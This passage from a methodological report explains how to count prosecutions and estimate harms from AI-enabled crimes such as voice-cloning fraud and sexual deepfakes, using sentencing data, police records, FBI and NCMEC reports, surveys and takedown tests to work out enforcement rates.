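Federal courts must send the Commission the main documents in every felony and serious misdemeanour case that ends in a sentence. For people sentenced in fiscal years 2014 to 2021, staff searched the indictments, plea agreements and presentence reports, which describe the offence and the offender for the judge. Their published search terms included "ransomware", "Silk Road" and any word containing "crypto". Staff then read the documents for each match and recorded which of the technologies, if any, the sentenced person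 had used. If only an accomplice had used them, staff left the sentenced person out.

The Commission found 2,590 people who had used technologies such as cryptocurrency or the dark web, less than 1% of the federal caseload. The annual number rose from 84 in 2014 to 482 in 2021. About a fifth of the 2,590 were sentenced for drug trafficking, a charge that doesn't show whether someone used these technologies. Recording the technology separately from the charge avoids the problem of charge substitution. The figures for each technology can't be added to get the number of people, because one person can use several. They add up to 3,228, which is 638 more than the number of people.

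The method covers only federal cases that reached a sentence, so it misses acquittals, dropped charges and everything in state courts. The results appeared about three years after the last sentences they cover, which is slow for tracking AI harms. The Commission did not code cases for AI use, but others could repeat the exercise with terms such as "deepfake", "voice clone" and "AI-generated". Researchers outside the Commission would have to work mostly from indictments and plea agreements, since presentence reports are generally confidential.

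### A marker in national statistics

Police could instead record the technology when they record the crime. Congress passed the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act in 2022, which led to a study by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their report, *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), proposes six categories: attacks on machines or data, fraud and other property offences, non-sexual acts against individuals, sexual acts against individuals, acts against groups, and acts in which technology was incidental.

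The panel recommends attaching these categories as a flag to the ordinary offence instead of keeping a separate list of cybercrimes. Police would record a ransomware attack as extortion and add the flag for an attack on machines. The panel also wants the FBI to make the flag mandatory in the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which collects crime records from police across the United States. Canada has had a cybercrime marker in its police statistics since 2004.

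The flag would not identify AI cases. Police would put a cloned-voice fraud in the same category as any other online fraud, and a sexual deepfake in the same category as a real nude image that a former partner posted. According to the Academies' news release, *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data* (Fuller, 2025), the categories should be amended later to account for technologies such as AI.

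NIBRS already has two markers for computer use, and neither has worked well. One records whether police suspect that the offender used computer equipment, and the other lists "cyberspace" as a possible location. The National Academies found that in 2022 police entered cyberspace in 121,439 records and computer equipment in 115,484, but both in only 34,869. Even among hacking offences, 1,714 records had the computer equipment marker, 1,921 had the cyberspace marker and 823 had both. Police also gave cyberspace as the location of some rapes, which the FBI's specifications don't allow. The FBI's current manual uses texting while driving as an example for the computer equipment marker. Police can record a ransomware attack as blackmail with both markers, but this does not appear to be common, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America*.

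These numbers suggest that an AI box on a police form would produce poor data unless officers had a clear definition and a reason to tick it. They may have a reason not to, because according to the National Academies, police commonly worry that new crime categories will raise their recorded crime rates and that many online offences will stay unsolved in their records. The panel suggests a special code for such cases so that local police are not blamed for them.

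There is no public sign that a British police force or the FBI has adopted an AI flag for recorded crime since Dorset and Northern Ireland reported having none in 2025. The closest British equivalent is the national fraud reporting service's tracking of reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, according to Brian Sims in *Security Matters* magazine. But victims can't always tell whether AI was involved, and these reports are complaints, not enforcement actions. The National Police Chiefs' Council said in *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* that the centre, due to open in April 2026, would be a source of expertise on criminal misuse of AI. It would be a natural place to write a common definition.

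British police flag robberies that involve a knife, which sets a precedent for flagging the means of a crime instead of its legal category. The Home Office's *Police recorded knife-enabled robbery offences methodology note* (2026) explains that the flag covers cases where a victim or witness believed there was a knife but never saw it. A flag for crimes involving AI would need a similar rule for victims who believe that a voice or picture was synthetic.

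This is a bad time to propose adding an AI flag to crime records in the United States. According to the FBI's *UCR Program Quarterly* (2025), an advisory board backed a five-year pause on new proposals for the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) because police agencies were struggling to keep up with more than 30 earlier changes. If the FBI's director accepted the recommendation, staff will not present new proposals until 2030. Changes required by a federal statute or executive order are exempt, so Congress could still require an AI flag.

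Even then it would take years. The same board recommended a marker for crimes involving drones in June 2022, and the director approved it that November. It entered the technical documents in June 2025, and agencies have until 2029 to comply with that version.

### Rules for counting

Until such a flag exists, anyone counting AI cases has to combine sources and state the counting rules. An invented example shows how much the count depends on those rules. In one year, prosecutors indict three people in a voice-cloning fraud, and all three plead guilty. The prosecutors issue press releases for the indictment, the pleas and the sentencing. They also charge a man over sexual deepfakes, first in a local court and then in a federal one, but announce only the federal charge. They seize a website whose owner they can't identify and issue a press release about the seizure.

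| What is counted | Voice-cloning fraud | Sexual deepfakes | Seized website | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Criminal cases in court | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| People charged | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| People convicted | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Five rules keep such totals apart.

1. **Fix the stage.** West Midlands Police recorded 904 offences of sharing or threatening to share intimate images in 2024/25, and 20 of them had led to a charge or summons. Either number is a fair answer to some question, but a trend that starts with one and ends with the other is meaningless.
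2. **Count defendants or cases, but not both.** An indictment can name several people, and a person can face several indictments. Victims are a different unit again: the West Midlands figures for 2024/25 list 907 victims, presumably because some offences had more than one. Seizures and other actions without a defendant need their own column.
3. **Remove duplicates.** Press releases, news stories and dockets often describe the same prosecution, and local and federal authorities may charge the same person over the same conduct. Matching on names and docket numbers finds most of the repeats. The dataset should still record the local charge, even if it doesn't add to the total.
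4. **Record the dates** of the offence, the charge and the outcome, as well as the day of the search. Recent figures change. When West Midlands Police released its data for 2025/26, which stopped in February, 105 of the 709 recorded offences still had no outcome. A count should also note when each law took effect, which would have prevented the confusion in Manchester.
5. **Publish the search terms**, along with the offence codes and the fields searched. Dorset and Greater Manchester both did this in their replies, and that's the only reason an outsider can tell that the 45 and the 2 measure different things.

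## Estimating how much harm there is

Greater Manchester's two crimes would be a large share of five sexual deepfakes but a tiny share of 5,000. To judge a case count, a researcher needs a **harm estimate**, a figure for how many incidents covered by the law probably happened in the same place and period. The estimate can come from complaints, hotline reports, surveys or direct tests, each with its own bias.

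### Complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 "AI related" complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893 million. The category was new in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

A complaint belongs in the category if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the count depends largely on what victims write. A grandmother fooled by a cloned voice won't mention AI if she thinks a person imitated the voice, and the better the clone, the less likely she is to suspect it. The category can also include complaints where nobody used AI against the victim. For example, a fake firm may have claimed to have an AI trading system or, on a literal reading of the definition, the victim may have asked a chatbot whether the offer was genuine.

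The uncertainty is greatest for investment fraud. According to the FBI, victims who filed complaints lost $8.6 billion to it in 2025, of which $632 million, about 7%, was in complaints tagged as mentioning AI. In its annual report, the FBI treats the difference as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, because fraudsters use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once and victims have little chance of noticing. But the difference doesn't prove it, since frauds that didn't involve AI would also go untagged. Based on complaints alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 100%, or slightly below 7% if some of the tags are wrong.

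The result also depends on whether a researcher counts complaints or dollars. Investment fraud makes up 19% of the tagged complaints but 71% of the tagged losses, with an average loss of about $145,000. Extortion ranks second by number of complaints, with 1,764, but accounts for 0.3% of the losses. An estimate in dollars would therefore barely reflect harms such as blackmailing a teenager with a fake nude. Victims who mentioned AI lost a little over $5 million to what the FBI calls "distress" scams, such as the call to the grandmother.

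Some of the FBI's figures are inconsistent. The FBI assigns each complaint one crime type, yet the table of AI complaints by crime type adds up to only 13,496, which is 8,868 short of the headline total. The losses in the matching table add up to about $799 million instead of $893 million. The number of complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency is 7,623 in the AI section but 8,712 in the cryptocurrency section. Staff may have produced the tables at different times, and the FBI warns that its classifications can change. Until the FBI explains the differences, it is safer not to combine numbers from different tables.

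Victims of sexual deepfakes often complain first to the platform that hosts the image. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people about reporting intimate images that others had made or shared without consent. They found the platforms' procedures hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen interviews can't show how many victims give up, but they suggest that when a complaints system gets worse, the harm can appear to shrink because fewer people complain.

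### Hotline reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, a hotline for suspected sexual exploitation of children. American companies must report abuse material they become aware of, but the law doesn't require them to look for it. In 2025 the hotline received 21.3 million reports, of which only about 170,000 came from the public, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies sent more than three quarters of all reports, so the total depends heavily on how hard a few firms search.

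Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. However, 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI business, which had detected suspected abuse material in datasets for training AI. Amazon's reports included nothing about an offender or a victim that police could act on. They are also weak evidence of crimes committed with AI, because a training set may contain ordinary photographs of abuse that someone posted years ago.

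| What the 2025 reports concern | Number (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Amazon's detections in training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering or submitting an abuse file with an AI tool, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse imagery by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000 |
| Other abuse material found in training data | 12,000 |
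| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse imagery | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

The six smaller rows add up to 330,000, but subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves 400,000. NCMEC rounds most of these figures down, which may explain the difference.

NCMEC says that more than 182,000 of the reports involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse imagery, which is the sum of the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 in the table. The 145,000 reports are the hardest to interpret, because a user may upload an existing abuse image to an AI tool without getting a new one out of it. Such a user has probably committed a crime anyway by possessing the original, and police could prosecute without mentioning AI. Without that group, 37,000 reports remain, of which only about 7,000 concern people who made or held AI-generated images.

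A researcher could therefore defend several harm estimates, from 7,000 to 182,000, depending on the offence. The 7,000 fits an offence of making or possessing the images, and the 37,000 fits one that also covers attempts. All of these figures are worldwide. Of all CyberTipline reports in 2025, 77% concerned uploads by users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and the rest were of unknown origin. If the AI reports follow the same pattern, about 16,000 of the 182,000 came from the United States. Comparing American prosecutions with the worldwide total would then make them look about eleven times rarer than they are.

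Companies also rarely mark files as AI-generated, much as American police rarely ticked both computer markers. The CyberTipline form has had an "AI-generated" option since October 2023. From January 2023 to December 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's own staff labelled more than 158,000. The staff figure is probably too low, because companies sent 61.8 million files in 2025 alone and analysts can only label what they recognise as AI-generated.

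Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the numbers. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Each copy may be a separate crime by a separate person, but estimating how many children have been abused, or how many fakes have been made, requires counting unique files. NCMEC had identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse imagery by the end of 2025.

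A change in the law can also greatly change how much harm is reported. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Congress passed the REPORT Act between those years, making such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the twelvefold rise to the new duty and thinks the later figure is closer to the truth.

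### Reports rise when police act

A police crackdown can also increase reports without any change in the law. South Korean police began a seven-month crackdown on sexual deepfakes on 28 August 2024. Reports rose from an average of 1.85 a day before the crackdown to 12.66 a day from 28 August to 25 September (367 in total), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*.

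Reports probably rose sevenfold because the crackdown persuaded victims, including victims of older images, that reporting might lead to action, not because people suddenly started making seven times as many deepfakes. News coverage probably contributed too, since the Korean press ran many stories about deepfake channels on Telegram that month. The figures cover only the first four weeks, when publicity was strongest, so they don't show how far reports fell afterwards.

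This effect can make an active country look worse than a passive one. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 sexual deepfake incidents in a year. In one, police show little interest, few victims come forward and prosecutors charge 10 people. The other country runs a crackdown.

| | Incidents | Reports | People charged | Charges per 100 reports | Charges per 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
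| Passive country | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Active country | 1,000 | 350 | 35 | 10 | 35 |

The active country charges more than three times as many people for the same amount of crime. But it charges half as many people per report, and nine out of ten reports there lead to no charge. It would look even worse in the first months of a crackdown, because victims can report an image in a day while an investigation may take a year.

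The last column gives the fair comparison, but in practice nobody knows the number of incidents. A researcher who has only reports can at least show the number of people charged beside the rate, and note any campaign, new hotline or change in reporting duties during the period. A better estimate of incidents requires a source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to contact the authorities.

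### Surveys

A survey asks a sample of people what has happened to them, including things they never told anyone about. In the ten-country survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% of the more than 16,000 respondents said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. If the respondents were a simple random sample, the margin of sampling error would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

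Wrong answers matter more. Some victims don't know that an image of them exists, and some people who aren't victims tick the wrong box or misread the question. The share who say yes is

r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true share of victims, s is the share of victims who say yes, and f is the share of non-victims who say yes. If every victim answers correctly but 1% of everybody else says yes by mistake, a result of 2.2% means that only 1.2% are victims. If nobody says yes by mistake but half of the victims don't know, the true share is 4.4%. The estimate has moved by a factor of more than three, although both assumptions are quite modest. False positives are a particular problem for rare harms, because non-victims vastly outnumber victims and even a small error among them produces many wrong answers.

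The wording of a question also determines what its answers can be compared with. Asking whether something has ever happened gives a lifetime figure, which a researcher can't compare with one year's charges. Asking about "the past 12 months" makes that comparison possible, but fewer people will answer yes. One in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 have been found to have been targeted with deepfake nudes, but it is unclear whether "targeted" includes threats to make an image that was never made. Ideally, a questionnaire would ask separately about making, threatening and sharing, since many laws treat these as different offences. It would also ask how respondents know the image was fake.

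Surveys of fraud usually ask about money, so one very large answer can distort the national estimate. Suppose one person in a survey of 1,000 American adults reports losing $500,000. That answer adds $500 to the average loss per person, which becomes $130 billion when scaled up to about 260 million adults. If the person meant to type $5,000, the estimate is about $129 billion too high. Large samples help, and so does checking the biggest answers individually.

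Even so, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, prefer large surveys to the alternatives. They reviewed 27 estimates of the global cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and warned that security companies have a commercial incentive to publish high estimates. Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year. This includes about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, which they calculated by scaling up an American academic survey to the whole world.

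Reversing that step gives a rough check on the FBI's complaints. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if losses are proportional to output, individual Americans lose about $50 billion a year. The people and businesses that complained to the FBI in 2025 reported total losses of $20.9 billion. By this estimate, complaints cover less than half of the money lost, and probably a smaller share of the incidents, since people are presumably more likely to report large losses than small ones.

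These figures don't separate the harm caused by AI from other harm. Lukosiute and colleagues put a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion around their total for cybercrime. If AI increased cybercrime by a fifth, the extra $100 billion or so would be too small to detect within that range. They conclude that the data are too incomplete for anyone to detect AI's contribution directly. Asking fraud victims in a survey whether AI was involved wouldn't solve this, because most could only guess. Victims of sexual deepfakes could answer more reliably, because they usually know that they never posed for the picture.

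### Direct tests

Researchers can also look for the harm themselves instead of asking people about it. This works best when a law requires something visible, such as a published document or the removal of an image.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have software audited for bias if they use it to help choose whom to hire or promote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years, July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors rechecked 32 companies that the department had looked at and found 17 potential cases of non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

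By the department's count, about 3% of the companies broke the law. If each of the auditors' 17 cases concerned a different company, the share would be 53%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because "potential" cases are not proven breaches and one company may account for several. The 32 companies also may not be typical of the city's employers. But the department and the auditors examined the same companies, so the difference comes from how they checked them.

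State auditors called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department responsible for enforcement took in complaints inconsistently and did little checking on its own initiative. Rejected applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down, so an estimate of harm based on complaints would have been close to useless here.

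#### Removal of reported images

The clearest example for sexual deepfakes is a test of X (formerly Twitter) described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). Researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of the other 25 after more than three weeks.

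Finding zero removals among 25 images doesn't prove that X never acted on nudity reports, since a true removal rate of 11% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the groups. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan news article, presents the result as evidence that legal pressure matters. American copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to respond to notices, while in 2024 no federal law required them to remove intimate images of adults.

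That changed on 19 May 2026, when the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal duty took effect, enforced by the FTC (2026). The obvious next step is to repeat the test, but nobody appears to have published a repeat by early December. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* examined the platforms' reporting forms in May. X's app had an option for reports under the Act. The reviewers couldn't find a dedicated option in TikTok's app, but TikTok had an online form. This kind of check can show whether victims have a way to request removal, but not whether the platforms comply.

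Repeating the test would be awkward under the new law. A valid request has to come from the person in the image or someone acting for that person, so researchers couldn't use pictures of invented people. Volunteers who let researchers use their faces and agreed to the posting could hardly tell the platform that they didn't consent. Researchers could instead follow real victims who are already filing requests and record when each image disappears.

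The fallback is to count complaints to the FTC, whose *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asks people to report any platform that hasn't acted after 48 hours. The number of complaints would be hard to interpret without the number of takedown requests, which only the platforms know. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published the day the duty took effect, urged them to add that number to their transparency reports. If the FTC received 100 complaints about each of two platforms, one that had received 10,000 requests would look far better than one that had received 200.

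#### Searching the sites

Researchers can also count the images or the sites that host them. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale inspected 400 candidate web addresses in February and March 2026. They found 88 sites hosting AI-generated intimate images of people who hadn't consented, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Of these, 38 existed only for that purpose. Counting sites measures supply well, but it doesn't account for their size, since one site may hold ten images and another 100,000.

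*Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a search of deepfake porn sites found 138 women politicians in the European Union among the victims. Searching the sites finds victims who never complained, including some who may not know the deepfakes exist. But researchers can match a face to a name only if the person is well known, so the method works for politicians and actresses but not for schoolgirls or former girlfriends.

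Images on a public platform are easier to sample. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) analysed sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot built into X, made in response to users' public requests. The data run from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after X announced restrictions on 9 and 14 January, so they can't show how much harm there was before the restrictions. They also exclude private use of Grok, deleted conversations and copies shared elsewhere. Human annotators judged whether each image was intimate, and other annotators might have classified some images differently.

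Sampling one site over time can mislead if its users move to other sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked posts and requests on 4chan and two other websites around the closure of a major deepfake site, when the Take It Down Act was also approaching. Activity rose on all three and stayed higher, and the researchers found no evidence that any of them was removing images. Measuring only the closed site would have shown the harm falling to zero.

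## Working out an enforcement rate

The **enforcement rate** is the number of enforcement actions at a named stage, divided by the number of harms in the matching place and period:

enforcement rate = actions at a named stage ÷ harms in the matching period

An enforcement rate can be a share of estimated harms or of the offences that police recorded, and anyone quoting a rate has to say which. If 5,000 people suffer a harm, police record 500 offences, and 25 of those lead to a charge, the rate is 5% of recorded offences but 0.5% of harms. The 5% figure is the **charge rate**, the share of recorded offences that lead to a charge or a summons (an order to appear in court).

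### Matching charges to offences

A charge may come a year or more after the offence, so a researcher has to decide which charges to match with which offences. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes two methods. The main one counts how many of the offences police recorded in a year have led to a charge so far. The alternative divides all charges from that year, however old the offence, by the number of offences recorded that year. This gives a fuller picture of police activity, but the rate can exceed 100% if police clear a backlog of a rare crime.

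The main method makes recent years look worse than they are, because many investigations are still open. For sexual offences that police recorded in the year to March 2025, the charge rate was 4.2% when the Home Office first published it and 7.4% a year later. The median time to a charge for sexual offences is now 284 days. Comparing the early 4.2% with an older year's updated figure could wrongly suggest that the charge rate had collapsed. It is safer to compare years over the same follow-up period, for example by counting only charges brought within 12 months of police recording the offence.

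Following each offence to its outcome also reduces the problem of charge substitution, since a charge for a different crime still counts. In the year to March 2026, 12.6% of charges for crimes with a victim were for a different offence from the one police had recorded, and the central data don't show which offence was charged instead.

### Correcting for unreported harm

Multiplying the charge rate by the share of incidents that police record gives an estimate of charges per incident. For intimate images, one clue to that share is that only 4% of people who reported abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, also reported it to the police, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council news release *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025). If the same were true of all victims, a charge rate of 5% would mean two charges per 1,000 incidents.

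The reasoning is a simple form of capture–recapture, which estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. It works if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study of police crash reports, lists this among the assumptions that fail most often, along with the assumption that everyone is equally likely to appear on a list.

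Both probably fail here. Some victims call a helpline because they don't want to involve the police, which would make 4% too low for victims in general. Others tell nobody and are on neither list, which would make 4% too high. So 4% is best treated as one scenario among several. If police record 20% of incidents instead, the same charge rate gives ten charges per 1,000.

### Correcting the search

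A keyword search for AI cases includes some records that don't belong and misses others that do. Someone with access to the records can estimate both errors by reading the matches and a random sample of everything else:

AI cases = matches × share that are genuine + other records × share that are genuine

Suppose a police force has 1,000 intimate-image offences, and a search for AI terms matches 40 of them. An analyst reads the 40 and finds that 30 involved AI. The analyst then reads 200 of the other 960 and finds five AI cases that the search missed, or 2.5%, which implies 24 among the 960. The corrected count is 54. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 38 to 85, because the estimate of missed cases depends on only five cases. The charges need the same correction, since dividing charges from the 40 matches by 54 would make the rate too low.

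Rafe and Das did this with 5,018,079 police descriptions of road crashes in Texas, where the crash database has no field for pregnancy, much as most police records have no field for AI. Their keyword filter matched 6,840 descriptions, and a classification model confirmed 5,333 of these. They then ran the model on 499,306 of the unmatched descriptions to estimate how many the filter had missed. People who couldn't see the model's classifications checked a sample. The final estimate was 5,467, with an interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

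The correction added only 2.5% to the count, but police have few ways to describe a pregnancy without using the word or a closely related one. They can more easily describe a fake nude without using any of the search terms, so a search for AI cases probably misses far more. Rafe and Das also estimate that the descriptions mention only about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics, and no search of the descriptions can find the rest.

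When software decides which records count, its error rates need to go into the estimate too. The usual tool is the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of genuine cases that the software accepts, and specificity is the share of other records that it rejects. The formula is unreliable when genuine cases are very rare. If the software wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of the Texas records, it would produce about 5,000 false cases, nearly as many as the genuine ones. Rafe and Das therefore applied the formula only to the keyword matches, about 78% of which were genuine.

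Britain already has an official system of this kind for knife crime. The ONS describes software that searches police notes for words such as "stab" and then applies a set of rules to each match. For the first 12 forces, it accepted 66% of the matches, rejected 13% and left 21% for the forces to check by hand. About half of those turned out to involve a knife or another sharp instrument. Home Office statisticians agreed with 98% of the automatic acceptances and 99% of the rejections. They audited only records that the software had picked out, so the results don't show how many knife crimes the software missed.

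Police forces differ on whether keyword searches are worth doing. Police Scotland told someone who asked about deepfakes that it did not consider them an accurate way to gather statistics. South Yorkshire Police searched the notes on 1,187 offences involving indecent images of children from the year to March 2024 and found no mention of "AI" or "artificial intelligence", but found "Snapchat" 152 times.

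A zero like South Yorkshire's still has a margin of error. *Missing data as data* explains the "rule of three": if something never occurs in n reports, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 1,187 offences that is 0.25%. But this is an upper limit only on how often officers write the words, and offenders may have used AI much more often.

### Third Way's three in 1,000

The best-known enforcement rate for online crime comes from the American think tank Third Way. Its 2018 report *To Catch a Hacker*, by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, estimated that 0.31% of reported cyber incidents lead to an arrest, or about three per 1,000. *Closing the Global Cyber Enforcement Gap* (Peters, 2018) calls the disparity between incidents and law enforcement actions the "cyber enforcement gap".

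The denominator was the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016. No agency published a national total of arrests, so Eoyang and colleagues assembled one:

| Who made the arrests | Arrests in 2016 |
|---|---|
| State and local police, for hacking | 581 |
| Secret Service, for cybercrime | 251 |
| FBI, assumed to match 2015 or 2014 | 49 to 105 |
| Sum | 881 to 937 |

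Their published range is 871 to 927, ten lower at each end, for no stated reason. The difference barely affects the rate.

They counted arrests because American authorities don't consistently report indictments and prosecutions. They warned that this could overstate the enforcement rate, as many arrests don't end in conviction. The only convictions they could find were the FBI's for internet fraud arising from the complaints, and there were nine in 2016. Around the same time, according to Third Way's *Where Are We Now?*, the Justice Department defined success as a favourable result in 90% of its cybercrime cases. A department can meet that target while bringing hardly any cases, because the percentage covers only the cases it chose to bring.

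The estimate has several weaknesses, and most of them make the rate too low. Most of the arrests were for hacking, but the complaints covered every kind of online crime. Police who arrested an online fraudster would probably have recorded the arrest as fraud, so it would be missing from the 581. Eoyang and colleagues thought at most 193,700 of the complaints described serious breaches or attempts. The local figure also came from only 6,849 police agencies. According to *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* (Mehta, 2019), agencies using the new reporting system covered less than a third of the population.

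If the missing agencies made hacking arrests at the same rate, the total would be about 2,100, which is 0.7% of all complaints, or 1.1% of the 193,700. These figures support fairly well the claim that only about one report in 100 leads to an arrest, but "three in 1,000" is much more precise than the data justify.

Eoyang and colleagues compared their rate with the FBI's clearance rates, which were about 18% for property crime and 46% for violent crime. But clearance rates are based on solved cases, while Third Way counted people arrested. Arresting one man who cheated 500 people could clear 500 cases but would add only one arrest to Third Way's total.

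The correction for unreported crime is weaker still. Eoyang and colleagues assumed that one victim in six reports, which reduces the rate to about 0.05%. Mehta cites the complaint centre's own estimate that it receives reports of 10% to 12% of incidents, and a Gallup poll that would put the share at about one in 90 and the rate at roughly 0.003%. These estimates differ by up to a factor of 15 solely because they use different sources for unreported crime.

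In 2020, Third Way was still quoting three arrests per 1,000 reports, apparently from the same calculation. Updating it would have been difficult because, as Mehta points out, the FBI had stopped publishing its own cybercrime arrests after 2015.

### Refuge's figures for intimate images

The British domestic abuse charity Refuge had better data, because police forces could link each charge to an offence. It asked all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales about offences of sharing or threatening to share intimate images between July 2021 and February 2026. Twenty-five forces provided usable outcomes, according to Jones in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*. They recorded 21,905 offences, of which 1,047 (4.8%) led to a charge or summons.

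In another 12,265 cases, police had identified a suspect but charged nobody. The victim withdrew, or didn't or couldn't support the case, in 6,848 of these. In the other 5,417 the victim did support it, but police lacked evidence. These figures allow a rough calculation of the losses at each stage:

| Stage | Offences left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Police recorded an offence | 21,905 | |
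| Police identified a suspect | at least 13,312 | 61% |
| The victim supported action | 6,464 | 49% |
| A charge or summons followed | 1,047 | 16% |

The table counts every case that led to a charge as one the victim supported, which may not always be true. If the victims who withdrew had continued to support their cases, and 16% of those cases had also led to a charge, there would have been about 2,150 charges, a rate of nearly 10%. The actual increase would probably be smaller, since some victims may withdraw because the evidence is poor.

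The remaining 8,593 offences, or 39%, belong to neither group, and Jones doesn't break them down. Police never identified a suspect in some of them. Others were probably still open, or ended in a caution or another outcome outside the request. The table therefore gives the figure as "at least 13,312".

Offences rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, while charges barely changed, from 236 to 233. The charge rate therefore fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, which Refuge (2026) presented as a decline. Some or all of the decline may come from unfinished cases. The data stop at the end of February 2026, so the newest 2021/22 offences had more than three and a half years to lead to a charge, while the newest 2024/25 offences had only about eight months. About 67 more charges would bring the later year up to 5.8%, and that is quite possible given how much the national rate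 for sexual offences rose in a year.

Data from one police force show how strong the effect can be. Greater Manchester Police (2026) reported 21 charges from 649 offences in 2024/25, but only eight from 646 in the eight months to February 2026. The force replied on 12 March, when the latest of those offences were less than two weeks old.

The figure of 646 may also be wrong. The force's breakdown of the same cases by the victim's sex adds up to 464, while the two totals match in all the other years, so somebody may have swapped the 4s and 6s. In Jones's table, the forces' offences add up to 21,925 instead of 21,905. Neither error would change the 4.8%.

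The rise in offences partly reflects a change in recording. Until 31 January 2024, forces didn't have to record threats to share an image as such, and a sharing offence required an intent to cause distress. Neither change necessarily explains the lower charge rate. In the eight forces that could count threats separately, the charge rate for threats was 5.1% in 2024/25, slightly above the overall rate of 4.5%.

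Eighteen forces are missing from the totals, including London's Metropolitan Police, the largest in the country. Charge rates vary considerably between forces, so the national figure could be somewhat higher or lower than 4.8%. An earlier round of Refuge's research, reported in The Independent's *Criminal charges for revenge porn still ‘woefully low’ as cases soar*, found 534 charges from 13,860 offences in 24 forces between January 2019 and July 2022, or 3.9%. The two rounds don't establish that enforcement improved, because they cover different groups of forces and allow different amounts of time for cases to finish.

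Most importantly for measuring AI harms, the 21,905 offences involve both real and fake images, and the central records don't separate them. So Refuge's figures give a charge rate for intimate-image abuse as a whole, and the rate for deepfakes could be higher or lower. Refuge also describes 4.8% as the share of perpetrators charged, but the police forces counted offences, and one person may have committed several.

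### Reading very small counts

Because AI cases are hard to find, a researcher often has to draw conclusions from a few dozen records. Suppose a force records 45 sexual deepfake offences and police are as likely to charge someone as in other intimate-image cases. The expected number of charges is 45 × 0.048, or about two. The chance of no charges at all is

(1 − 0.048)^45 ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

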